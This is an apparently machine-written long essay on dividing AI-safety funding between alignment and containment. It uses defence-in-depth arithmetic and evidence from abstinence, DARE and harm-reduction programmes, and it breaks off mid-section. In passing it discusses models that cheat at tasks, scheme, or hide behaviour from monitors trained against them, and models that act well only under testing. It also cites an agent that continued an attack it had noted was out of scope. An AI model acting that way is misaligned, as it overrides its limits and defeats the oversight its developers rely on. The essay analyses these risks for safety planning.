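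Barak's argument therefore depends on the size of k and on how much warning defenders get. He suggested that 5,000 biologists trying to anticipate attacks would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much damage as possible, a ratio of 100 to 1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural immune systems might not recognise. He thought attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to 1, partly because most large plants might die even if antibiotics kept people alive. Another commenter thought the bacteria would be too hard to make and could ultimately be countered. Barak said he was no expert in biology and was unsure whether intelligence was what limited either side. Despite his doubts about mirror bacteria, Greenblatt thought people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI more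 capable than themselves.

Scher also disagrees that powerful AI should be spread widely. In another discussion, he compares each project to build human-level AI to a draw from an urn that contains some misaligned systems. If each draw carried an independent 5% risk, three projects would carry a combined risk of about 14%. He would therefore prefer fewer projects under tighter control. Barak worries that this approach could leave a small group of people with control over everyone else.

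### Where the aligned majority comes from

Barak's condition requires most of the world's powerful systems to be aligned. One commenter thought this unlikely because misaligned systems are easier to build, so companies that took more care would fall behind. Barak expects customers to pay for alignment because it makes AI more useful. The commenter replied that a deceptive system would seem just as useful until it was too late.

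Barak's evidence against widespread deception comes from current models. In *It's 2030* he describes their failures as "bounded misalignment". The models may misunderstand a task or cheat at it, but they generally do not pretend to do it while secretly pursuing something unrelated. If so, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. He admits that more capable models might scheme. People could then no longer rely on the monitors as defenders, and the balance of computing power would favor the defenders much less than it had seemed to.

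*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025) argues that gradual progress will expose smaller failures first, so any catastrophe would come after many missed chances to prevent it. But Barak agrees that once society depends on AI throughout its infrastructure, extinction would be quite possible if all the models turned malicious at the same time. He argues that humanity could survive some misaligned superintelligences, provided that most of the others are aligned.

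## The case for funding both, and the arithmetic of a split

Barak's argument that humanity can survive some misaligned models depends on most of the others being aligned, so even people who put preparation first need somebody to work on alignment. People who put alignment first need something to limit the damage until that work succeeds. The third group, which includes two of the leading AI developers, therefore funds both. Simple arithmetic shows when splitting a budget is better than concentrating it.

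### Developers that plan for both

The Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues uses alignment as its first line of defence and containment as its second. To align a model, researchers improve how well they judge its work, use those judgments to train it, and look for unusual situations where it might still behave badly. Judging the work becomes difficult once the model is better at a task than the people checking it. One proposal is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge learns of errors they would otherwise have missed.

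Shah and colleagues think the first line could be enough in principle, but they include the second because they expect that "in practice there will remain some holes". A model may behave badly in situations unlike those in its training, which can't cover every situation.

DeepMind still holds this view. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the 2025 plan the best statement of their team's overall vision and describe new work on both lines. The team now helps align Google's current Gemini models, because it thinks progress on them has a good chance of carrying over to later ones. It has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor the AI agents the company uses internally.

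OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among five core principles. The company thinks no single measure is likely to make AI safe, so it layers several, an approach it takes from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. Many of its layers are forms of alignment, such as teaching a model safety values and training it to handle conflicting instructions. Others, such as monitoring after release and information security, are containment. A company could therefore follow the principle and still spend nearly everything on training.

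In 2026 OpenAI had to strengthen both kinds of protection at once. According to its account of its safeguards for long-running models, it paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents. It rebuilt its safety system around defence in depth, with monitoring that follows a model's whole course of action, and tried to make the model less inclined to act without permission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that the company had moved computing power to monitoring as well as to alignment research. OpenAI promised in a policy statement that year to keep working on alignment, monitoring and defensive systems.

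Advocates of defence in depth often use a health example. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) cites vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which always prevents infection but which together reduce the risk substantially. The report warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own. An update to the report that November described developers as adopting the strategy across training, release and monitoring.

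*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with a "unitary model", in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique. It argues that no single technique can guarantee the level of safety that a potential catastrophe requires. If people will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a single technique could fail no more than 1 time in 10,000, but two techniques could each fail 1 time in 100, provided their failures are independent.

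### Three chances to stop an extinction

The usual argument for splitting the money comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global catastrophe, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. A danger has to get past all three layers, so the chance that it causes extinction is

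p = c × g × e

Let c be the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. The overall chance of extinction, p, is the product of the three. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, p is 1%. The risks that most deserve attention are those with a realistic chance of getting past every layer of defence.

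Prevention in this model covers more than alignment, because access limits and monitoring can also stop a misaligned model before it causes a catastrophe. To separate the two, c can be written as

c = m × h

where m is the chance that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned model and h is the chance that the model then causes a catastrophe. Alignment lowers m. Containment lowers h, g and e.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their scheme to an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They call its origin "unseen" because nobody knew of a learning algorithm that could behave this way. The damage would probably grow in a few large steps, which would leave few opportunities to respond, although blocking even one step would help a great deal. Resilience is also harder than against a natural disaster such as an asteroid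 impact, because a hostile AI system might anticipate survivors' plans and act against them. All three layers could therefore be weak in the same scenario.

### Counting halvings

Someone who wants to reduce p has to choose which factor to work on, and comparing reductions in percentage points is misleading. In the example above, taking ten points off c halves it, which lowers p from 1% to 0.5%. Taking ten points off g cuts it by only a fifth, which lowers p to 0.8%. Taking ten points off e reduces it to zero, which removes the risk completely.

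Proportional changes are easier to compare, because halving any one of the factors halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with the money available. Halving twice leaves a quarter of the risk, and halving ten times leaves about a thousandth, whichever factors are halved.

Some layers should get nothing under this rule. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and people can do little at that point to keep it local. So g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on that stage and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. The layer is ruled out because reducing g would cost too much. A value near 1 would not be enough to rule it out, since halving g would be as valuable as halving any other probability.

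The first two views on AI safety can be put in the same terms. MIRI thinks that h, g and e would all be close to 1 for a misaligned superintelligence and that no realistic spending would lower them much. If so, containment should get no funding, even if alignment is also unlikely to succeed. (MIRI's preferred policy, a halt to development, lowers m instead.) People who put preparing for misaligned models first think m will stay close to 1, because some developers will neglect alignment whatever others do. If so, more alignment research won't help much. Both conclusions follow from the rule if the estimates are right. People who fund both believe that money can still lower factors on each side.

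### When a split beats a single layer

If the price of halving the risk stays constant within each layer, all the money should go to the cheaper layer, even though both layers work and their factors multiply. Suppose each halving costs 1 unit of money through alignment and 2 units through containment, however many halvings people have already bought. Spending ten units on alignment buys ten halvings and leaves 1/1024 of the original risk. Moving two of those units to containment gives up two halvings and buys one, which leaves 1/512.

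Splitting the money makes sense only if each further halving of risk costs more than the last. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect such diminishing returns. Once people have made the easy improvements to one layer, the next improvement may be cheaper in another.

Ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to justify a split, though. If every halving costs the same, the first reduces a 40% risk by 20 points, the second by 10 and the third by 5. Each unit of money achieves less than the one before, but the layer where a halving is cheaper should still get everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on spending to prevent security breaches, in which the last bits of vulnerability cost the most to remove. The same pattern would appear if every halving cost the same, so the result gives little support to a split.

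An example with rising prices shows how a split can come out ahead. Suppose x units spent on alignment multiply the risk by (1 + x)⁻², and y units spent on containment multiply it by (1 + y)⁻¹. The share of the original risk that remains is

R = (1 + x)⁻² × (1 + y)⁻¹

These formulas are invented. They make alignment the more productive layer, but each further improvement to either layer costs more. The first halving through alignment costs about 0.41 units, and each later one costs about 1.41 times as much as the one before. The first halving through containment costs 1 unit, and the cost then doubles each time.

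To find the best split, compare what a little more money would achieve in each layer. Extra alignment spending reduces the remaining risk at a proportional rate of 2/(1 + x) per unit, and extra containment spending reduces it at a rate of 1/(1 + y). If one rate is higher, moving money to that layer helps. At the best split the rates are equal:

2/(1 + x) = 1/(1 + y), so x = 1 + 2y

With 10 units to spend, x + y = 10, which gives x = 7 and y = 3. The table compares this split with others.

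| Units on alignment | Units on containment | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/121 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/200 |
| 7 | 3 | 1/256 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/216 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/128 |
| 0 | 10 | 1/11 |

The best split leaves less than half the risk that alignment alone would. Putting seven units into alignment halves the risk six times, and putting three into containment halves it twice more. A seventh halving through alignment would take about 3.3 units, more than the two containment halvings combined.

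Splitting the money matters more than the exact division. Even the split of 3 and 7, which gives most of the money to the less productive layer, does slightly better than funding alignment alone. Someone who accepts the example in broad terms doesn't need precise estimates to benefit from splitting.

### How large the budget has to be

A total budget of 1 unit or less should all go to alignment. The first money spent on containment reduces risk at a rate of 1 per unit, and alignment does better than that until it has received a full unit. Above 1 unit, containment's share grows with the budget. It is 25% at 4 units and 30% at 10, and it approaches a third. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the general point that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is relatively large.

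The economist Charles Jones estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, based on the value people place on their own survival. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

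Budgets that large would probably be well above the size at which splitting the money does more good than funding one layer alone. But Jones calculates what societies should be willing to spend, and actual budgets may be much smaller. A small charity shouldn't copy the split that would be best for the whole world. If other funders have neglected one layer, the charity may do the most good by spending its whole budget on that layer.

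### If one of the layers might not work

The example so far assumes that both kinds of work succeed to a known degree, but funders may worry that one of them will achieve nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment research fails completely, and otherwise the formulas hold. Spending all 10 units on alignment then leaves an average of 10.7% of the original risk, nearly all of it from the case where the research fails. The split of 7 and 3 leaves 2.9%. The best split becomes roughly 3.5 units for alignment and 6.5 for containment, which leaves 1.9%.

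A small doubt about whether alignment will work can therefore move most of the money to containment, even though alignment remains the better investment whenever it works. The same doubt about containment matters much less. If containment has a 10% chance of achieving nothing and alignment is certain to work, the best amount for containment falls only from 3 units to about 2.2.

Greater pessimism about containment can still justify putting everything into alignment. In this example, containment should get money only if its chance of working is above 2/11, or about 18%. Someone with MIRI's view of superintelligence might well put the chance below that. But they would also need to be confident that alignment research works. MIRI is not, which helps explain why it recommends a halt instead. For people who are unsure about both containment and alignment, that uncertainty is probably a better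 reason to split the money than diminishing returns.

### When protections interfere with each other

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, might slow research on a treatment, but they might also make it harder for terrorists to operate. Either kind of interaction changes the best split.

AI developers face a similar problem when they use a monitor in training. Shah and colleagues warn that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving could teach it to hide the behaviour. The model might then score better while the monitor became less useful, so money spent on alignment would have weakened containment. Interactions can also help, as when interpretability research improves both training and monitoring.

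A theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows how an interaction between two measures can eliminate the case for funding both. In the model, a defender divides a fixed budget between preventing attacks, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and detecting them, which reduces ordinary, reversible harm. But detection also pushes attackers towards irreversible targets, which makes catastrophic harm worse. The defender should split the budget if the attacker's capability is below a certain threshold and spend it all on prevention if it is above.

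This is close to the opposite of Barak's view that detection matters more than prevention. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that detection redirects attackers towards worse targets. That is plausible for a determined criminal who expects to be caught, but less clear for a misaligned model. The theorem also holds the attacker's capability fixed, whereas AI models keep improving. If the theorem did apply to them, a defender who was right to split the budget this year might have to put everything into prevention a few years later.

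### Harms short of extinction

Most harm from AI will not threaten extinction, and for smaller harms the size of the damage matters as well as its likelihood. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. A burglar alarm makes a break-in less likely, while a safe reduces what a burglar can take. Alignment is mostly self-protection. Backups are self-insurance, because they reduce what a company loses if a model deletes its files without making the deletion less likely.

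If P is the chance of a loss and L is its size, the expected loss is P × L, so halving either P or L halves the expected loss. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $10,000. Better alignment could cut the chance to 5%, or better backups could cut the damage to $50,000. Either would reduce the expected loss to $5,000.

The company might still prefer the backups. With better alignment, it could lose $100,000 in a bad year, which might bankrupt it. With better backups, it would never lose more than $50,000. People who dislike large losses therefore have a reason to favour containment when the expected savings are equal. This reason is weaker for extinction, which resilience can make less likely but not less severe.

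Smaller harms also affect the choice among Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers. Return to the earlier figures, where c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, and suppose that a catastrophe costs 1 unit if it stays local, 10 if it becomes global and 100 if it ends in extinction. The expected loss is

(0.2 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 10) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100) = 0.1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2

Halving c reduces this to 1, halving g to 1.1, and halving e only to 1.55. All three reduce the chance of extinction equally, but prevention also stops local and global catastrophes. A government that cares about those should spend more on prevention than someone concerned only with extinction. In AI, this favours access limits and monitoring as well as alignment, since each can stop a catastrophe before it starts.

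### What the calculation assumes

The case for a split assumes that money can improve both layers. That is uncertain even for prevention. A well-funded programme can still fail to change the behaviour it targets, and a model can learn to pass safety tests without becoming safer. The size of each improvement also matters, because a layer that money barely improves should get little or none of it.

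The worked example also assumes that the layers fail independently. The formula p = c × g × e doesn't require this, because g and e are the chances of failure when the earlier layers have already failed. But developers usually test each protection separately, and those tests overstate the value of a second layer if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose alignment fails 10% of the time and monitoring misses 10% of bad behaviour in tests. If the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is 1%. If the misaligned models are mostly deceptive and monitoring misses half of their bad behaviour, the rate is 5%.

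The case for a split also depends on protection not changing people's behaviour. In the worked example, the best split leaves a little less than half the risk that alignment alone would leave. If developers trusted their containment enough to take slightly more than twice the risk, by releasing models sooner or giving them more access, the advantage would disappear.

Finally, people need time to respond. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly if developers add computing power and research effort gradually, so people will get some warning about each generation of models from the one before. But they don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, they think progress could accelerate until people have very little time to notice a problem and react. In that case g would stay close to 1 unless the response was ready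 in advance, and money for emergency planning would be better spent on preventing the failure.

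## What prevention-only health programmes achieved

The case for splitting money between prevention and harm reduction assumes that money can improve prevention. Health researchers have tested this for decades, mostly in programmes that urge young people not to have sex or take drugs. Most of these programmes achieved little. The implications for alignment depend on why they failed.

### Four abstinence programmes

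In 1996 the US Congress set up a fund for abstinence education as part of welfare reform. From 1998 the federal government allocated $50 million a year, and the states had to contribute up to $37.5 million more. The "exclusive purpose" of each programme had to be teaching the benefits of not having sex. Teachers also had to tell pupils that sex outside marriage was likely to harm them psychologically and physically.

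Congress then authorised a scientific evaluation, which the research company Mathematica carried out. Devaney, Fortson and colleagues (2007), in *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, surveyed 2,057 young people four to six years after they joined the study, when their average age was about 16 and a half. At the start, the researchers had randomly assigned 1,209 of them to a group that could attend an abstinence programme and 848 to a control group that could not.

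The programmes were fairly intensive. According to HHS, the US health department, all four offered more than 50 hours of teaching. Girls in Miami had a class every day for a school year, and children in Milwaukee could attend after school every day for up to four years. The other two programmes were in Powhatan, Virginia, and Clarksdale, Mississippi.

The two groups ended up almost identical:

| At the final survey | Programme group | Control group |
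|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| Had not had sex in the past year | 56% | 55% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had sex | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Had had four or more partners | 17% | 16% |
| Had sex in the past year, sometimes using a condom | 17% | 17% |
| Had sex in the past year, never using a condom | 4% | 4% |

The programmes may have had some effect even though 51% of each group had had sex. The relative risk is 1, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.92 to 1.09, so the programmes might have reduced the share who had sex by up to 8% or raised it by up to 9%. Results for a single site are less certain. In Miami, 48% of the programme group had gone without sex in the past year, against 43% of the control group, but with only 480 girls the difference could easily be due to chance.

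The programmes did change some beliefs. Pupils who attended were slightly better than the control group at picking out sexually transmitted infections from a list of diseases. They were also more likely to say that condoms never prevent HIV (21%, against 17% of the control group). Yet the two groups used condoms equally often, so neither change had a visible effect on what pupils did.

Many pupils in the control group had other lessons about sex. Milwaukee's schools, for example, taught contraception from fifth grade, when children are about ten. The trial therefore measured what an abstinence programme added to ordinary schooling, which is what a government needs to know before paying for one.

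### Abstinence with and without condoms

Four programmes could be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at many others. In 2007 a team led by Kristen Underhill searched 30 databases for trials of abstinence-only programmes in high-income countries and found 13, with 15,940 participants, all young Americans. The results appear in *Abstinence-only programs for preventing HIV infection in high-income countries*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research.

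Underhill's team found no consistent effect on unprotected sex, number of partners, condom use or the age at which people first had sex. In one trial, fewer participants than controls reported having sex, but the researchers followed them for only two months, and six other trials found no significant difference. In another, participants reported more infections and pregnancies than controls did, but many people had dropped out and other trials did not find the same harm. One good result and one bad one among 13 trials is about what chance would produce if the programmes made no difference.

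The same team had more encouraging results for programmes that also taught safer sex. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* (Underhill, Operario and Montgomery, 2007) covers 39 trials with about 37,724 young people in the United States, Canada and the Bahamas. The programme improved at least one kind of sexual behaviour in 23 trials, and no trial found a harmful effect.

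Counting trials in this way can exaggerate the benefits. Suppose a programme has no effect and a trial measures ten separate outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

At that rate, about 9 of the 39 programmes would appear to work even if none did. In fact, 23 appeared to work. Luck should also have made roughly as many programmes look harmful as helpful. The benefits are therefore probably real, unless researchers left bad results out of their reports. Underhill and colleagues did not have the data to test for that.

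The programmes seem to have changed some things more than others:

| Outcome | Trials that measured it | Trials with a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Condom use | 26 | 14 |
| How often people had unprotected vaginal sex | 12 | 6 |
| Number of partners | 13 | 4 |
| Whether people had vaginal sex | 21 | 5 |
| Whether people had started having sex | 19 | 4 |
| Pregnancy | 7 | 2 |
| Other sexually transmitted infections | 3 | 0 |
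| HIV infection | 0 | – |

About half of the trials that measured condom use found an improvement, compared with about a fifth of those that measured whether people had started having sex. The trials differed too much in size and design for an exact comparison, but the harm reduction in these layered programmes seems to have worked better than the prevention. Dworkin and Santelli add that if the main benefit of such teaching is to delay sex by three to six months, its long-term value is very limited.

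The evidence on infections is much weaker than the evidence on behaviour. No trial tested whether participants caught HIV, and those that covered other infections mostly relied on participants' own reports. Infections were also so rare that a programme could prevent half of them without showing a measurable effect.

Contrary to Dworkin and Santelli's account, Underhill and colleagues list one trial that directly compared abstinence-plus with abstinence-only teaching. It followed only 388 participants for six weeks, so it can hardly settle which approach is better.

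Some researchers have compared whole states because good direct comparisons are lacking. Stanger-Hall and Hall (2011), in *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates*, looked at the laws and policies of 48 US states. States that stressed abstinence until marriage averaged 73 pregnancies a year per 1,000 teenage girls, compared with 56 in states that covered abstinence as part of broader sex education. The difference remained after they adjusted for income, education and ethnic makeup. They suggest that abstinence-only teaching may be contributing to teenage pregnancy.

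That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. States that emphasise abstinence may also differ in things like religion or access to clinics, and some may have adopted the policy because they already had many teenage pregnancies. The randomised trials avoid these problems, and overall they suggest that abstinence-only programmes neither help nor harm.

### An exception that did not repeat

The best evidence for an abstinence-only programme comes from a trial that John Jemmott of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues published in 2010. According to NIMH's *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors*, they recruited 662 Black pupils aged 10 to 15 from four schools in low-income city neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned each pupil to one of five courses. One taught abstinence, one taught condom use, two taught both, and a control course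 covered general health.

Among pupils who had not had sex before the trial, 33% of those who took the abstinence course had started two years later, compared with 49% of the control group. None of the other courses had a significant effect on this. The two that taught both abstinence and condom use reduced the share of pupils with several partners from 14% to about 9%. No course significantly affected whether pupils used condoms consistently.

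Unlike the courses Congress had been funding, the abstinence course encouraged pupils to wait until they were better prepared for the consequences of sex, without insisting on marriage. Its teachers were told not to disparage condoms and to correct pupils who underestimated their effectiveness. By contrast, Dworkin and Santelli cite a 2004 congressional review that found false or misleading information in 11 of the 13 most widely used abstinence-only curricula. The Guttmacher Institute's *Review of New Study on a Theory-Based Abstinence Program* describes Jemmott's course as the first abstinence-only programme to delay sex in a randomised trial, but adds that the evidence against "until marriage" programmes remains valid.

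Zhang, Jemmott and Jemmott (2015), in *Mediation and Moderation of an Efficacious Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention*, later tried to work out why the course had succeeded. Pupils who took it came to believe more strongly that abstinence would benefit them, and those beliefs made them less likely to plan to have sex or to start having it. Beliefs about the dangers of sex did not explain the result, which raises doubts about requiring the federal programmes to teach those dangers.

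What Works Clearinghouse's *Quick Review of the Report "Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention"* (2010), written for the US Department of Education, called the trial well run but warned that testing several outcomes makes chance findings more likely. The main comparison covered only pupils who had not yet had sex, about 100 in each group, so the relative risk of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.97, which only just excludes no effect. Two of the trial's researchers receive royalties from sales of the curriculum.

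Other researchers then tested the same eight-hour course on 1,319 pupils in Yonkers, New York, most of them Hispanic. HHS's *Promoting Health Among Teens Abstinence-Only Intervention* (2020) reports that the teachers delivered 92% of the planned content and about 85% of pupils attended both days. A year later, pupils who had taken the course were no less likely to have had sex than those who had taken a general health course.

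The two trials can be partly reconciled, because the Yonkers pupils came from a different background and one year is a short time to wait for children of 11 or 12 to start having sex. But the second trial was much larger and gives good reason to doubt that the original result would hold elsewhere. In its entry *Promoting Health Among Teens! (Abstinence Only)*, Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, a register that schools can use to choose programmes, rates the course "promising" based on Jemmott's trial alone.

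### The limits of fuller sex education

Sex education that covers contraception has a better record than abstinence-only teaching, though much of the improvement is in pupils' knowledge. In *What is best practice in sex and relationship education?*, Pound, Denford and colleagues (2017) drew on 37 reviews covering 224 studies. They concluded that comprehensive courses can improve knowledge, skills and attitudes, while abstinence-only programmes do not improve behaviour. Health clinics in or linked to schools seemed to do more, reducing both sexual activity and teenage pregnancies.

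Knowledge does not always lead to safer behaviour. HHS's *Reducing the Risk* describes an evaluation of a sexual health course. Pupils who took the course learned more about risk and became keener to avoid it, but after two years they reported taking the same risks as pupils who had not taken it. The course was one of three programmes in a larger study, and Abt Global's *Teen Pregnancy Prevention Study Finds Benefits* reports that another, in which clinics worked with girls individually, changed behaviour.

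Results for infections and pregnancies are also disappointing. The 2016 Cochrane review *School‐based interventions for preventing HIV, sexually transmitted infections, and pregnancy in adolescents* found eight trials of school programmes meant to reduce them, with 55,157 adolescents. It found little evidence that lessons alone improve sexual health. It also concluded that paying or otherwise rewarding young people for staying in school might reduce pregnancies, but that more trials were needed to confirm this.

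*Development of Contextually-relevant Sexuality Education* cites a review of 60 studies by Weed and Ericksen, who are critics of comprehensive sex education. They judged that comprehensive courses in schools had failed to reduce pregnancies or infections, or to increase condom use, a year after the courses ended. They thought some abstinence programmes had done better. The Mathematica trial and the failure in Yonkers make the claim about abstinence programmes hard to accept, but Weed and Ericksen's doubts about comprehensive courses are similar to Cochrane's.

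Population data are slightly more favourable. Mark and Wu (2022), in *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births*, studied 55 US counties where organisations received federal money for fuller sex education. The funding reduced the teenage birth rate by more than 3%. That figure covers all teenagers in a county, including those who never took a course, so the effect on participants was probably larger. A 3% reduction would be almost impossible to detect in a school trial, which may explain why the trial results and the population data seem to conflict.

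Comprehensive sex education courses have a modest advantage over abstinence-only ones. Lessons generally have weak effects, and adding information about condoms does not overcome this. Results were more promising in clinics, where staff could offer individual help.

### Police officers in the classroom

Drug education has had similar trouble. Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or DARE, began in Los Angeles in 1983 and sent police officers into schools to teach children to resist pressure to take drugs. By 2007 it had reached 26 million American children and was running in more than three-quarters of US school districts. Federal spending on it had risen to $750 million a year.

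Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 20 evaluations of the programme. Because different studies measured drug use in different ways, they converted the results to a common scale:

d = (average of the DARE group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary, and here a positive d means DARE helped. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. For drug use, Pan and Bai found an average d of 0.05. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a typical DARE pupil did better than about 52% of pupils who had not taken the course. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

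The average effect on attitudes and social skills, such as self-esteem and resistance to peer pressure, was 0.10, which was still tiny. It was smaller in studies that used more rigorous methods or followed pupils for longer. One study that checked pupils after ten years found a drug-use effect of −0.05, so any early benefit had gone.

DARE stayed popular anyway. Parents and teachers liked the officers, and the president declared a National DARE Day every year. Pan and Bai suggest that the slight improvement in attitudes may help explain this support. An earlier review by Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?*, had found that DARE reduced drug use less than more interactive programmes did. In 2012 DARE's scientific advisers recommended a different curriculum, according to *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*.

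### Treatment for people who already use drugs

The case for abstinence is somewhat better in treatment. *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions* (O'Leary, Ralphs and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies covering 15,255 homeless adults with drug or alcohol problems. Unlike harm reduction services, abstinence-based services required people to stop using drugs or alcohol to stay in the programme.

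They measured effects in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning less drug or alcohol use:

| Compared with usual services | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinence-based services | −0.28 | −0.65 to 0.09 |
| Harm reduction services | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Rewards for not using drugs or alcohol | −0.47 | −0.72 to −0.21 |

The average favours abstinence-based services, but the first two intervals both include zero, and O'Leary and colleagues concluded that the choice between the approaches made little real difference. Because the usual services were mostly abstinence-based, a result near zero for harm reduction means that people used about as much as they would have in a programme that demanded abstinence. More than half of the papers were of low quality, usually because too many participants had dropped out.

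The clearest success was contingency management, which gives people vouchers for staying off drugs or alcohol. Its goal is abstinence, so it is an important exception to the poor record of prevention. It rewards people immediately each time they succeed, whereas DARE relied on lessons having an effect years later.

The review also measured only how much people used, so someone who still takes heroin but no longer overdoses would count as a failure, even though that is a success for harm reduction. Deaths matter a great deal in this group, since official British figures cited by O'Leary and colleagues linked 37% of 778 deaths among homeless people in 2019 to drug poisoning. Needle exchange and methadone programmes have to be judged on infections and deaths as well as drug use.

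### Is alignment more like a lesson or a vaccine?

The weak results come from one kind of prevention, which tries to persuade people not to do something they may want to do later, often after several years and among friends who are doing it. Other kinds of prevention work extremely well. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. Two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective, a relative risk of about 0.03, whereas the relative risk for having sex in the Mathematica trial was 1.

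Vaccines succeed where abstinence teaching fails because they prepare the immune system in advance, so their protection does not depend on a person's later decisions. The vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, protects even people who never abstain. Like a condom, it prevents infection but not sex. The success of vaccines is therefore not evidence that abstinence teaching works, but it does show that money spent on preventing harm at its source is not generally wasted.

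Alignment is supposed to work like a vaccine. Developers change the model itself before release, and every copy has the same change. They also control almost everything the model learns from, whereas Jemmott's teachers had eight hours with each pupil. If a training method fails, developers can adjust it and start again, which nobody can do with a child.

The methods developers use now are more like lessons. Developers reward a model for behaviour people approve of and hope it will behave the same way in situations the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent noted that an attack was outside its intended scope and carried on anyway. This shows that a model can state a limit correctly and still ignore it, though one incident does not establish that training usually fails this way. The pupils in the Reducing the Risk evaluation also understood the risks better without taking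 fewer of them.

Developers' measures of success are also closer to those used in sex education than to those used in vaccine trials. A vaccine trial counts infections, and observation doesn't change how a virus behaves. Most of the abstinence trials asked teenagers what they had done, and some teenagers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Similarly, a model may behave well only during a safety test. Unlike those researchers, though, developers can record everything an agent does in real use.

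Vaccines also have an easier target than alignment does. The measles virus has changed so little that vaccines developed in the 1960s still work, while flu changes so fast that it needs a new vaccine most years. AI changes faster than either, and developers have to prevent goals that nobody has identified, in models that do not yet exist. Alignment might one day work as well as a vaccine, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

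The abstinence trials apply more directly to people who want to stop developers from building powerful AI. An open letter asking companies to hold back is similar to abstinence teaching, and the companies have strong reasons to ignore it. MIRI's proposed treaty is different because governments would enforce it. None of the health trials tested anything that coercive, so they are evidence against relying on appeals but provide little evidence about an enforced ban.

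The most useful lesson for alignment funders is probably that when a method does well in its developer's own tests, outsiders should test it again, on different models and over a longer period, before anyone cuts spending on containment because of it. Jemmott's course looked good when its creators tested it but had no detectable effect when others did. DARE spread across the country because it was popular.

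Even if a method of preventing misalignment worked as well as the measles vaccine, containment would still be necessary. The vaccine fails in about 3 of every 100 people who receive both doses, and some people never receive it, so health services still isolate patients and trace their contacts when measles breaks out. Vaccination makes this easier, because once about 95% of a population is immune, the virus spreads poorly and even unvaccinated people are fairly safe. Aligned models, by contrast, would protect people from a misaligned one only if somebody had assigned them to defence.

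## Whether added layers multiply protection

Because neither alignment nor containment is likely to be perfect, the case for funding both depends on how well they work together. Their effects multiply if each reduces the risk by the same proportion whether or not the other is in place. The combined protection is weaker than that if the same conditions defeat both, and stronger if one makes the other more effective.

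### Methadone and clean needles

The clearest health example comes from two services for people who inject drugs. Methadone, an opioid that patients take by mouth, reduces how often they inject. Clean needles reduce the danger of each injection that still takes place. As long as the risks are small, a person's chance of catching hepatitis C in a year is roughly

injections per year × chance of infection per injection

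so halving both factors should leave a quarter of the risk.

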